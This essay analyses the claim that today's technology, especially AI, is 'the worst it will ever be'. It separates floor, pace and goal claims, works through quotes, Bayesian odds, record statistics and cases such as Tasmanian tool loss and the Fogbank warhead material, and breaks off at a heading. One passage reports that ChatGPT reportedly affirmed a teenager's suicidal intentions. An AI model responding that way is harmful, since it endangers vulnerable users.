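# The "worst it will ever be" argument about technology: what it proves and what it does not

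## What the claim says and who makes it

The "worst it will ever be" argument is a common reply to criticism of a new technology. When a critic says that a chatbot makes up facts, or that a virtual-reality headset has too few good games, someone answers that today's version is the worst anyone will ever use. In the 2020s, people usually make the argument about artificial intelligence, especially large language models. These are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they produce text by predicting one word after another.

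The phrase can express three claims of very different strength. The *floor claim* is that a technology will never be worse than it is today. The *pace claim* is that it will keep improving at a stated or implied speed. The *goal claim* is that it will reach the level a particular use needs by a stated or implied date. Speakers seldom say which they mean, and some switch between them within a single answer.

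### Altman, Weil and Mollick

In 2024, a questioner at Stanford University told Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, that the company's ChatGPT was phenomenal. Altman replied that ChatGPT was "mildly embarrassing at best" and that GPT-4 was, by a wide margin, "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use", according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024).

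OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Open challenges for AI engineering*, recalled that people quickly saw it was the best model available. Yet about a year later, Altman described it as an embarrassment when defending two OpenAI policies. One was "iterative deployment", the company's habit of releasing imperfect products early so that the public and its institutions have time to react and the company can learn from how people use them. The other was its spending, and Altman said he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, as long as it stayed on course to create far more value than that.

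The floor claim alone could not support that second defence. If every future model were only no worse than GPT-4, $50 billion a year would be a lot to spend. The defence also needed a pace claim, which Altman made elsewhere in the same talk. He expected a big jump in intelligence from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and another from GPT-5 to GPT-6, The Decoder reported, and he said that "we are not near the top of this curve". Later models have since provided a test of that claim.

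Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, came closer to the usual wording in April 2025. In Lenny's Podcast's *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* (2025), he said he tries to remind himself that today's model is "the worst AI model you will ever use for the rest of your life". Just before that, he had said that OpenAI used to release a new GPT model every six to nine months, but that its newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were arriving every three or four. He had also said that the price of using a model had dropped about a hundredfold in a couple of years, based on his rather hesitant recollection of what GPT-3.5 had cost compared with GPT-4o mini, a small later model. He had compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval,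 which he put at 18 months.

Weil's comparison is arithmetically sound, since doubling every 18 months multiplies a quantity by about 2.5 in two years, compared with his figure of 100. But the hundredfold figure applies only to price. Weil also said that the models were getting smarter, faster and safer, and that they made up fewer facts with each version, but he gave no rates for these improvements. His figure therefore does not show that AI in general improves tenfold a year.

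Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the idea the last of four rules in his book *Co-Intelligence* (2024): "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use." A person can act on an assumption without believing it. On The Art of Manliness' *Podcast #1,065*, the host asked Mollick why this was a guideline, and he called it probably the most accurate thing in the book. He said that the systems were improving faster than he had expected a year earlier, and that most people inside the AI laboratories did not seem to expect development to end soon. Earlier in the conversation, he had described an exam that specialists wrote to be very hard, on which the best models' scores had risen from 2 or 3% to between 18 and 28% in six to eight weeks. His advice was modest, that people should retry a task in a month or two if AI cannot do it now.

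Mollick told Big Think that "we don't know how good these systems are going to get," though he thought near-term improvement very likely. He added that even if work on the core models stopped at once, there would be another ten years of making them work better with tools and in industry. His book describes four possible futures, as summarised by Knowledge at Wharton: AI stays roughly where it is, it grows linearly, it grows exponentially, or it becomes a threat to humanity's existence. He considered the two growth scenarios the most likely. Speaking to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2024), he explained the rule by saying that it was still early and much was still being built.

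People often drop this caution when they repeat the rule. It seems to be missing even from part of the book. In the passages a reader marked for Lynch Insights' *Co-Intelligence*, the AI you are using now "is going to be the worst AI you will ever use", without the word "assume". Big Think's writer introduced the rule by saying that AI is only going to get better. *Worst AI Principle*, a personal web page by parmsam, goes further and recommends designing workflows as if the next version will have solved the specific weaknesses a user sees today. This turns Mollick's suggestion to check back in a month or two into a claim that AI will reach a specific goal by a deadline.

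### Before the AI boom, and since

Around 2016, virtual reality enthusiasts gave critics much the same answer, though without the phrase "worst it will ever be". In the week that Sony launched its PlayStation VR headset, Destructoid's *If VR is the future, I’m stuck in the past* reported on tweets by Palmer Luckey, founder of the headset maker Oculus. Luckey told people not to worry about bad coverage, because the coming revolution would be so much bigger than a bad review here or there. In TechRadar's *No, of course VR isn't any good yet*, a columnist who had spent four days with an unfinished HTC headset complained about people who tried it for a few minutes and then decided that they "didn't like VR". The "yet" in the headline implies that VR would get better.

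Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, made a similar claim to business leaders at the World Economic Forum. In *Justin Trudeau's Davos address in full*, Trudeau (2018) said that the pace of change had never been so fast and that "it will never be this slow again". His claim is about the pace of change rather than the quality of a technology, and it is stronger than the AI slogan because it rules out a slowdown as well as a decline. He saw "enormous potential" in this, but within a few sentences he turned to automation and AI, and to workers for whom technology was "a threat to their jobs". He said that their anxiety was valid, and that companies that booked record profits while cutting benefits would have to give something back.

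None of this shows who coined the AI version. Altman and Mollick were both using forms of it in 2024, and neither credits the other in his version.

By the second half of 2026, some of the same people were qualifying the claim. Altman conceded on a podcast that AI would take longer than he and others had expected to become as mainstream as Google's search engine or the iPhone. In *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time*, Wright (2026) quotes him as saying that changing people's behaviour "is much harder than the tech nerds realize", and reads this as backtracking. The concession somewhat weakens the impression left by Altman's Stanford remark, but it is compatible with everything he said there about the models themselves, since a model can get a lot smarter while most people's habits stay the same.

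In November 2026 Tao Lin, who works on AI safeguards at Anthropic, spoke in a personal capacity to Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. He wanted people to know that AI would soon be more capable than they personally were and "able to defeat you". Townhall's *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026) reported that Lin expected AI to match or beat the best human experts in almost every field around the end of 2027, and mass unemployment to come much later, because companies need time to put AI to work and to build robots. He wanted AI research to slow to a quarter of its current speed.

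### Four uses of one sentence

People who say that today's version of a technology is the worst it will ever be may be predicting, advising, answering a critic or warning. They need different evidence in each case.

Altman took a fair risk of being wrong, because he named GPT-5 and GPT-6 and said that each would be a lot smarter than the last. Weil's prediction has to hold for the rest of the listener's life, and he did not say by what standard he would judge a model the worst.

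Advice can be good even when the prediction behind it turns out wrong. Someone who follows Mollick's advice and retries a failed task every month or two loses only a few minutes if nothing has improved. Weil told software developers that if their product barely works because it is at the edge of what current models can do, they should keep building, because the models will catch up in a couple of months. He calls this "model maximalism", which the show notes of Lenny's Podcast describe as building for abilities that are just emerging instead of working around present limits. A company that follows Weil's advice risks salaries on both the pace claim and the goal claim, so it needs much better evidence than Mollick's reader does.

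The claim changes the subject most when someone uses it to answer a critic. Weil had been talking about a film director who used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to try about 50 versions of a transition between two shots. An effects company would have needed a month to make him two. The host, Lenny Rachitsky, imagined listeners objecting that Sora was not ready and could not match what they saw in a cinema. He answered that this was the worst it was going to be and that it would only get better. That answer accepts the objection and shifts the discussion to what Sora will do later. Weil's own story offered a better answer. The director used Sora only to explore ideas, which it could already do well enough, and still went to the effects studio for the final shot.

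How fair the reply is depends on what the critic said. The people who irritated the TechRadar columnist had judged a whole technology by half an hour with an unfinished device, so it was reasonable to remind them that the device would improve. Many of the sceptics Destructoid described were making a narrower point, that there were too few good games to justify the cost of a headset. A revolution some years off doesn't help someone deciding whether to buy one now. In the autumn of 2026, a journalist wrote in the Tom's Guide article *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* that her own headlines should not turn a prediction about what AI might eventually do into a claim about what readers can use today.

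Those who use the claim as a warning expect the same progress but fear it. Lin thinks more capable AI is more dangerous, so for him the idea that today's systems are the weakest anyone will face is bad news. One of his critics, Werdmuller (2026), accepted much of this in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon*, agreeing that AI was useful for some core tasks and would become more so. But he rejected the idea that a single scale of productivity could rank people against machines, and he thought Lin was wrong about how AI would take jobs. He argued that AI only has to be good enough and cheap enough for someone to decide that replacing you is profitable, and people make that decision. Townhall's columnist was more suspicious, and observed that frightening talk about AI's power also helps to sell it.

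### Worse by what measure, and for whom

A *measure* is the quantity by which people judge "better" and "worse", such as cost, speed, accuracy or reliability. The claim has no definite content without one. Big Think reports Mollick as saying that AI's capability doubles every five to nine months, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what has doubled. The same model can also be judged good or bad depending on the measure. Mollick's example is a chatbot that could write a decent sonnet about strawberries, with every line starting with a vowel and one of them about space travel, but could not count the letter R in "strawberry". By his account, that weakness lasted until January 2025.

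The *frontier* is the best performance any existing system has reached on a measure. The *available version* is what a given user can get at a given price and under given rules. The two can differ widely. In a December 2023 passage that Willison reposted on his weblog, Mollick described asking audiences which model they had used. Almost every hand went up for the free version of ChatGPT and almost none for GPT-4. So GPT-4, which Altman would soon call the dumbest model his listeners would ever have to use again, was better than anything most people in those rooms had tried. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Willison quoted Mollick's complaint that users who did not pay to choose their model sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the switch might even happen within a conversation.

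A *regression* is a later version doing worse than an earlier one on a stated measure. A *stall* is a long period in which a measure that used to improve hardly changes. Mollick's standstill scenario would be a stall if it came about and lasted. Today's AI would then still be the worst anyone uses from now on, but later AI would be hardly any better.

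## What follows from "never worse than today" and what does not

Let x(t) stand for how well a technology does on some measure at time t, with higher numbers meaning better. The floor claim is then:

x(t) ≥ x(now) for every later time t.

"Never worse than today" rules out only a future level below today's. It holds for a technology that never changes again, one that slowly approaches a ceiling just above today's level, and one that doubles every year. It also holds for a system that improves for five years and then falls back to today's level.

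The pace claim adds a speed. If the measure rises by at least r points a year, then:

x(t) ≥ x(now) + r × (t − now), with time in years.

This needs an extra premise, that whatever produced the past gains will go on producing them at that rate for the whole period.

The goal claim is that x(T) ≥ g, where g is the level a use needs and T is the date. To make it, someone has to know g and have a reason to think progress will be fast enough, and last long enough, to reach g by then. A pace claim can be true while the goal claim is false, since five points a year will not close a 20-point gap in three years. A single breakthrough can also make a goal claim true without any steady pace.

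In Stanford eCorner's transcript, Altman's remark about GPT-4 ended with "by a lot". This implies a large improvement, which is a stronger claim than "never worse than today", but it gives no date. In the note that recommends designing around the next version, parmsam calls a clumsy AI tutor "the floor, not the ceiling". Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much better AI tutors can get.

The claim that a technology will never be worse than today is most useful to people whose needs the technology already meets. A company that needs 90% accuracy and already has it can build on the system without worrying that accuracy will drop, provided the 90% figure describes the version the company can actually buy. The claim is less useful to critics, who are usually dissatisfied with the current system.

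### Two systems that start at 90%

Suppose two programs check insurance claims, and each gets 90% of them right today. Program A gains two percentage points in the first year, and each year after that it gains half as much as the year before. Program B halves its error rate every year.

| Year | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 92% | 95% |
| 2 | 93% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 98.75% |
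| 4 | 93.75% | 99.4% |

Both satisfy the floor claim, and both get better every year. But A's gains add up to at most four points, so it never passes 94%, while B passes 99% in year four. If an insurer needs 99%, only B will ever be good enough, and the insurer can't tell from the floor claim which of the two it has bought.

Slowing progress does not explain why A fails, because B slows down in the same way. B's yearly gains are 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, each half the last. After n years A stands at 94 − 4/2ⁿ and B at 100 − 10/2ⁿ, so the two curves have the same shape but different ceilings. Neither a critic who points to shrinking gains nor an enthusiast who points to continuing ones has therefore shown whether a system will reach its target. Real technologies often follow an S-shaped logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens near a ceiling that is hard to estimate early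 on. Inferring from A's good first year that more of the same will lead to 99% is what critics of AI call the first-step fallacy.

The answer also depends on what the system is used for. If 93% is enough, both systems reach it, B in its first year and A in its second. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI agents, systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or editing files. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if someone checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

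### How little the floor claim counts as evidence

The floor claim does not prove fast progress, but learning that it is true should make fast progress a little more likely. By Bayes' rule, the new odds of fast progress are the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the claim is to be true if progress is fast than if it is not.

Take two hypotheses, fast progress and a stall, and start with even odds. If progress is fast, assume that the floor claim is certain to hold. If the technology stalls, assume that it holds with a probability of 95%, because people usually keep the gains they have made even when they stop adding to them. Then:

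P(fast, given the floor) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.513.

So someone who gave fast progress a 50% chance moves to about 51%, and someone who gave it a 20% chance moves to just under 21%.

The 95% is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure. The floor claim would raise a person's confidence from 50% to 90% only if it held in only about one stall in nine, which means that most technologies that stopped improving would also have to get worse. If the floor held for ten years in a row, and each year counted as separate evidence of the same strength, the probability would still rise to only about 63%.

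A measurement of how fast a technology is improving can be much stronger evidence of fast progress than the fact that it will never be worse than today. Suppose a test score jumps by an amount that is 80% likely under fast progress and 10% likely under a stall. If the two were equally likely before the test, that result raises the probability of fast progress to about 89%.

The claim that a technology will never be worse than today is much more informative when it fails than when it holds. Under the assumptions above, a single drop below today's level would rule out fast progress. That is too strict for real products, which sometimes have a bad release during a decade of fast progress, but a regression would still be more informative about the pace of progress than another year without one.

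### Better on one measure and worse on another

Most technologies can be measured in several ways, and one measure can improve while another gets worse. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether today's version is the worst, because they have different measures in mind.

In an example from AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agents' tools fail on purpose. Over those two years, the models' accuracy rose much faster than their overall reliability score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

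The parts of that score also changed in different ways. The models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, so that when they said they were 80% sure, they were right closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and chose how to average the parts, so the size of the gap could differ with other benchmarks, set-ups or ways of averaging.

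Under their formula, consistency can fall because accuracy has risen. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose a new model succeeds in three runs out of five on a task the old model never solved. Accuracy on that task rises from 0 to 60%, and consistency drops from 1 to 0.04. The new model is better for someone who can check the result, but someone who has to rely on it unchecked may have found the old one easier to plan around, because they knew not to give it that task.

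Failures also differ in how much damage they do. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, most of an agent's failures are commonly harmless and a few are catastrophic. An agent could therefore fail less often each year and still do more total damage if the remaining failures are the catastrophic ones.

The argument can also shift from the technology to the service built on it. Prospect's *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (2025) argues that web search is worse than it was a decade ago, even though the algorithms behind Google and Bing have improved, because spammers and marketers have outpaced the engineers. In 2015, an engineer could have correctly called that year's search algorithms the worst anyone would ever use, but a user who took this as a promise about search results would have been disappointed.

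Rock, in *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, applies the same distinction to chatbots. He thinks the technology may well keep improving while the experience of using it gets worse, because AI companies are under pressure to make a profit and advertising is an obvious way to do it. This is a forecast, based mainly on what happened to Amazon, Google and Instagram. AI-RDN's *Why AI feels worse even as it gets better* complains about price: the chatbots' raw ability may be holding up while access to it shrinks for anyone who will not pay a lot. In that case, the best models can be no worse than today's even though the version available to those users is.

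### Charts that cannot fall

People often support the slogan with a chart of the best result so far, such as the top score to date on a test. This kind of chart cannot go down, because when new results are worse, the previous best stays in place. The floor claim is therefore true of every such chart, even one showing the highest total anyone has thrown with a pair of dice.

Charts of the best result so far can also rise without any underlying improvement. *Records in a changing world* (Krug) reviews the mathematics. If results vary at random and nothing is getting better, each of the first n results is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the newest one sets a record is 1/n. Adding up those chances gives an expected number of records of roughly ln n + 0.577, which is about three in the first ten attempts and five in the first hundred, counting the first result as a record.

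Records come faster when more people try. If the number of attempts doubles every year, the chance that a given year brings a new record approaches one half, even though the typical attempt is no better. Records also come faster if results vary more around the same average.

Records can still be good evidence of progress once we allow for this. Krug describes an analysis of Olympic records by Yang, who estimated that the pool of athletes grew by about 8% from one Games to the next. That growth alone would produce a record in a given event at only about 7% of Games. Athletes broke Olympic records far more often, so the growing pool could not be the whole explanation, and later researchers modelled athletes who were improving.

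A flat chart of records doesn't show whether the field is getting stronger or weaker. Collantes, Senefeld and colleagues (2024), in *Sex differences in elite track and field performances*, looked at six athletics events, and in all six the women's world record dated from between 1983 and 1988. They suspect steroids, since sports bodies introduced random drug tests outside competitions only around 1990. The women's records in the 100 metres and the shot-put have both stood since the late 1980s. But when Collantes and colleagues listed the hundred best women ever in each event, the median year of their best marks was 2014 for the 100 metres and 1988 for the shot-put. The field in the 100 metres therefore kept getting stronger after the record was set, while the field in the shot-put probably got weaker, since the 35 years after 1988 produced only about half of its hundred best women.

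Average performance can get worse even while a record stands. *Speed Trends in Male Distance Running* cites research on the big cycling tours in which average speeds levelled off or declined after 2005, when testers got better at detecting the blood-boosting drug EPO, although routes, distances and weather also change from year to year. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the airspeed record as an example of progress that stopped. That record has stood since aircraft reached about 3,500 km/h, and a chart of it would look the same even if every aircraft flying today were slower than the ones in service when it was set.

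AI developers can also choose which attempts the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by having people vote between two answers. It found that companies could privately test several versions there and publish only the one that scored best, and that Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The best score in such a group is partly due to luck, so it overstates how good that version is.

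*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how much it matters when a developer tests many versions of a model and reports only the best. Because versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, 27 of them raised the lead a model needs for statistical support only as much as 5 to 19 independent tries would, in the scenarios it considered. The paper also found that in 391 of 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the gap was too small to rule out chance, even before any allowance for hidden tries. This is a good reason to ignore a model's move from fourth place to third, but not to doubt large gains over several years, because models from different years often differ by much more than neighbours on a leaderboard do.

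### As an answer to criticism

Prospect describes the phrase as a kind of punctuation. An enthusiast shows off a new image generator or an automated customer-service agent, then reminds the audience that today's AI is the worst they will ever use. The phrase does little harm after a good demonstration, but it becomes a problem when someone says it to a critic.

If a critic says that a fault will always be there, "this is the worst it will ever be" is a relevant reply, but taken literally it does not answer the objection. A technology could keep the same fault forever and still satisfy the floor claim. The reply answers the critic only if the listener takes it to include a pace claim.

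Saying that a technology will never be worse than it is today does not answer the complaint that it is doing harm now. Prospect mentions the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who reportedly discussed his plans for suicide with ChatGPT before he died. His family claims that the chatbot affirmed his intentions, and OpenAI has acknowledged shortcomings in how ChatGPT responds to such users. Whether a later model would have responded better matters a great deal for future users, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI should have released the model Raine used.

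The critic's case can even be stronger if improvement is certain. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example buys System B now and uses it on 1,000 claims a year. The system will make about 188 wrong decisions in the four years before it passes 99% accuracy. If everyone knows a much better version is coming, the insurer gives up less by waiting and has a good reason to keep its human staff on the job until then.

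Altman's case for iterative deployment is a better reply to a complaint about present harm, because he argues that we have to accept some faults now to get improvements later. But it needs two premises that the slogan does not contain. The improvement has to depend on releasing the product early, and it has to justify the harm to the people affected, who may not be the people who benefit later.

Another reply resembles the slogan and is often fair. Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* discusses a post by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company and told critics that the tools they had mocked six months earlier were no longer the ones in use. That claim is about the present, so anyone can try the current tools and see whether a criticism still applies. Techdirt's answer, as its headline makes clear, was that people who defend AI should be honest about the harm it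 actually does. A newer version answers that objection only for the harms it has fixed.

Rock raises another objection to the slogan, which he calls dangerous because it makes people complacent while companies are still deciding how their AI products will make money. He wants users to complain when a product fails them or starts to exploit them. If he is right that products stay good partly because people complain, using the slogan to quiet critics makes it a little less likely to come true.

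### The shorthand defence

The best defence of the slogan is that hardly anyone means it literally. People who say "the worst you will ever use" have usually watched a technology improve quickly, and the phrase is shorthand for expecting that to continue. Big Think's article on Mollick's rule supports this reading. After stating the rule, it describes the progress from GPT-3, which it says wrote like a sixth grader, to GPT-4, which it compares to a new doctoral student, and then gives Mollick's doubling time of five to nine months. The show notes of Lenny's Podcast follow Weil's version of the slogan with exponential gains in capability and steep falls in cost, all in the same sentence.

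On this reading, the Bayes calculation above is irrelevant because the speaker's evidence for fast progress is the trend, not the floor claim. A measured trend can change the odds substantially. A critic who replies only that "never worse" does not imply "much better" is right about the logic but does not address the speaker's factual claim.

This defence requires the speaker to show the trend, starting with what is being measured. The show notes describe capabilities as "increasing exponentially" without naming a measure. The speaker also needs to give the rate, since something that doubles every five months grows about 28-fold in two years, and something that doubles every nine months grows about sixfold. Both rates fit Mollick's estimate, but a company deciding whether to wait for the next model might choose differently depending on which is right. The figures should also come from versions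 that people can get, tested in the same way each time, because record scores rise partly through luck and the number of attempts.

"Never worse than today" also leaves open when AI will improve. *How to argue with an AI booster*, a long and hostile newsletter from Where's Your Ed At, advises readers to interrupt anyone who begins a sentence with "AI will", get them to agree to a date, and hold them to it. The tone is rude, but the request for a date is reasonable, and it applies equally to sceptics who say AI has stopped improving.

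A speaker who meets these demands can give the insurer a useful estimate of how good each system could get. If the gains keep halving, the system that scored 90, 92 and 93% over two years has a ceiling of 94%, and the one that scored 90, 95 and 97.5% has a ceiling of 100%. Three results are weak evidence that the gains will keep halving, so the speaker would still need some other reason to believe it, such as knowing what causes the remaining errors and whether anyone can fix them.

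## How technologies keep their gains and how they lose them

The floor claim is modest, but there is a good argument that it is usually true. When a company releases a new version of a product, the old version often remains available. Anyone who finds the new one worse can keep using the old one, so the best version they can get is at least as good as before.

To put this more exactly, let A(t) be the set of versions a user can get at time t, and let best(t) be the score of the best one in the set, on whatever measure the user cares about. If no version ever leaves the set, and no version gets worse with age, then:

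best(t) ≥ best(now) for every later time t.

Adding items to a collection cannot make its best item worse. A software company could release ten bad word processors in a row, and a writer who liked the 2010 version would be no worse off as long as she could still run it.

The argument depends on the old version staying available and working as well as it used to. Users also have to be free to choose it, and able to tell which version suits them better.

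### What keeps an old version available

Bicycles as good as today's will very likely still be on sale in 2040. Engineers have written down how to make them, many companies in many countries manufacture them cheaply, and millions of people still want them. If one company replaces a good model with a bad one, its customers can buy from a competitor.

A product is much less likely to be lost if it has many independent makers. Suppose each maker has a 20% chance of giving it up in the next ten years. If there are five makers and they stop for unrelated reasons, the chance that all of them give it up is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if all five would stop because their customers had left, having five is hardly safer than having one.

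Continued demand therefore matters most in the long run. It pays for factories and spare parts, and for new workers to learn from experienced ones. Competition means that a company loses sales if it withdraws a good version, whereas a company with no rivals can replace a product its customers like and still keep the customers.

### Tasmania and the problem of imperfect copies

A skill that nobody has written down lasts only if each generation learns it from the one before. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model of how a population can lose such skills without anyone deciding to give them up, and applied it to Tasmania.

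People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and cut the Tasmanians off from the mainland for the next ten thousand years. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

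The Tasmanians may never have had some of those things. The clearest evidence that they lost something comes from their bone tools, which archaeologists have found in Tasmania from at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago, there was one for every fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had vanished from the archaeological record. Henrich thinks the Tasmanians probably lost warm clothing too, because they seem to have used some of the bone tools to make it. Their stone tools improved slightly over the same period.

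In Henrich's model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in a group of N learners. Most of them fall short, typically by an amount α. Their results also vary, with a spread of β, so a few lucky or inventive learners end up better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them. In each round, the group's average skill changes by:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

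The −α term is what the group loses through bad copying. The rest is what it gains by copying its best member instead of an average one. This gain grows with N, because the best person in a large group is usually better than the best in a small one. Average skill rises if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577) and falls if N is smaller.

The table shows what this means for two imaginary skills, with β set to 1.

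| Skill | α | Learners needed | Change per round with 4,000 learners | Change per round with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to copy | 6 | about 230 | +2.87 | +1.26 |
| Harder to copy | 8 | about 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.74 |

When the group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, it keeps improving at the easy skill but starts to lose the hard one. The 800 is Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania. He started with about 4,000 people, then left out children, older people unlikely to take up anything new, and half of the remaining adults, because men and women did different work. The α values in the table are only illustrative. Henrich did not measure α or β for any real tool, and hoped that experimental archaeologists would.

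The model fits a record in which stone tools improved while bone tools disappeared. It also explains why lost skills stayed lost. A gifted Tasmanian might have reinvented the barbed spear, but with too few people to learn from her, later copies would have got worse until the skill was lost again. The model assumes that people everywhere are equally clever. N is the number of people who learn from one another, so a small group in regular contact with its neighbours can have a large N.

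Henrich found hints of similar losses in the Pacific. The people of the Torres Islands, in northern Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century they had only bamboo rafts that were useless for fishing and too flimsy for travel beyond the local islands. On the largest of the nearby Banks Islands, people had forgotten how to make canoes and were slowly relearning the skill. Henrich admits that the evidence, which the anthropologist Rivers published in 1912, is not detailed enough to favour any particular model.

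### The dispute over population size

Some researchers think the Tasmanians gave up tools and habits that were not worth the trouble. One suggested that grease and ochre on the skin protected people from the cold better than clothes did. Another argued that the Tasmanians did not need fish because they had seals and seabirds to eat. In 2006, the anthropologist Dwight Read argued more broadly that their technology was adequate for where they lived.

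Henrich had already answered this kind of argument in 2004 by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Like the Tasmanians, its people lived on cold, windy islands and hunted seals and birds. But they had bows, fishing nets, barbed spears, sewn capes and bark canoes, and they made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they traded techniques with larger groups to the north. This is good evidence against the idea that a cold coast makes such tools pointless, although a single comparison cannot rule out every local reason for giving up a particular tool. Henrich replied to Read separately in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006).

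Others have suggested that small groups lose skills through bad luck, for instance when the only two people who can make a net die young. Henrich doubts that luck alone explains the losses in Tasmania, because a useful tool that vanished by chance should sometimes have come back over thousands of years. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, allow for both causes and add that large populations have more inventors.

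Krist Vaesen and three colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2016. According to Leiden University's summary of their paper, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), there are no data from which to infer that population size directly affects how fast a group innovates, and the Tasmanian record conflicts with the population models' predictions. *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) extended the criticism to the Old Stone Age in general, where archaeologists had got used to explaining changes in culture by changes in population.

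Researchers also disagree about how people learned. If children mostly copied their parents, few would have copied the best toolmaker on the island. Henrich replies that copying parents slows the gain or loss of skill but doesn't change the threshold, as long as people sometimes copy the best practitioner.

The evidence now extends well beyond Tasmania. Fogarty (2017) lists four experimental studies of population size and culture, and five statistical studies, one of them by Read, of how complex different societies' tools and customs are. Experiments can show whether small groups are bad at passing on complicated tasks, but they cannot show that this happened in Tasmania several thousand years ago.

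Even the facts are partly in dispute. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which most Australian archaeologists take to mean that people stopped fishing. But one researcher has argued that the bones came from the stomachs of seals, so the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich asks why seal bones would then continue after the fish bones stop.

If the Tasmanians lost bone tools they would have liked to keep, the floor claim failed, whether or not population size was the cause. If Read is right that their simpler tools served them just as well, the claim failed only when measured by tool complexity.

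### Fogbank

Written records do not always contain enough to prevent losses like Tasmania's, even though they let a reader learn from someone long dead. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that US submarines carry on their missiles. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s at a plant that stopped work in the 1990s. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank.

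The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank, almost everyone who knew how had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

NNSA knew this was one of the biggest risks in the programme. It planned to practise at the pilot plant until a new plant opened in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. The new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and resumed only in 2004. NNSA had also considered a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make. It dropped the idea partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, although its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

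In March 2007, NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, but only $22 million was spent on solving the production problems. Another $23 million paid for work on a substitute, and $24 million kept the assembly plant ready during the delay.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that explained the cause of the problem. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new Fogbank came out purer than the old. The warhead needed the impurity, so they had to change the process to make the material as impure as before, even though anyone judging by purity would have thought the new Fogbank was better.

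NNSA denied that it had ever forgotten the recipe. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that the closure of the old plant and the loss of experienced staff had made the work harder, and that the new material was at least as good as the original. The Center thought GAO's report showed that bad planning was at least as much to blame as the loss of trained people. Both may be right, but the floor claim still fails, because NNSA could not make usable Fogbank in early 2007, whatever written records it had.

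The United States still had Fogbank in its old warheads but had lost the ability to make more. No rival company could have supplied it, because the material was secret. The floor claim can therefore be true of things people already own even when it is false of things they want to buy or build.

### Crewed flights to the Moon

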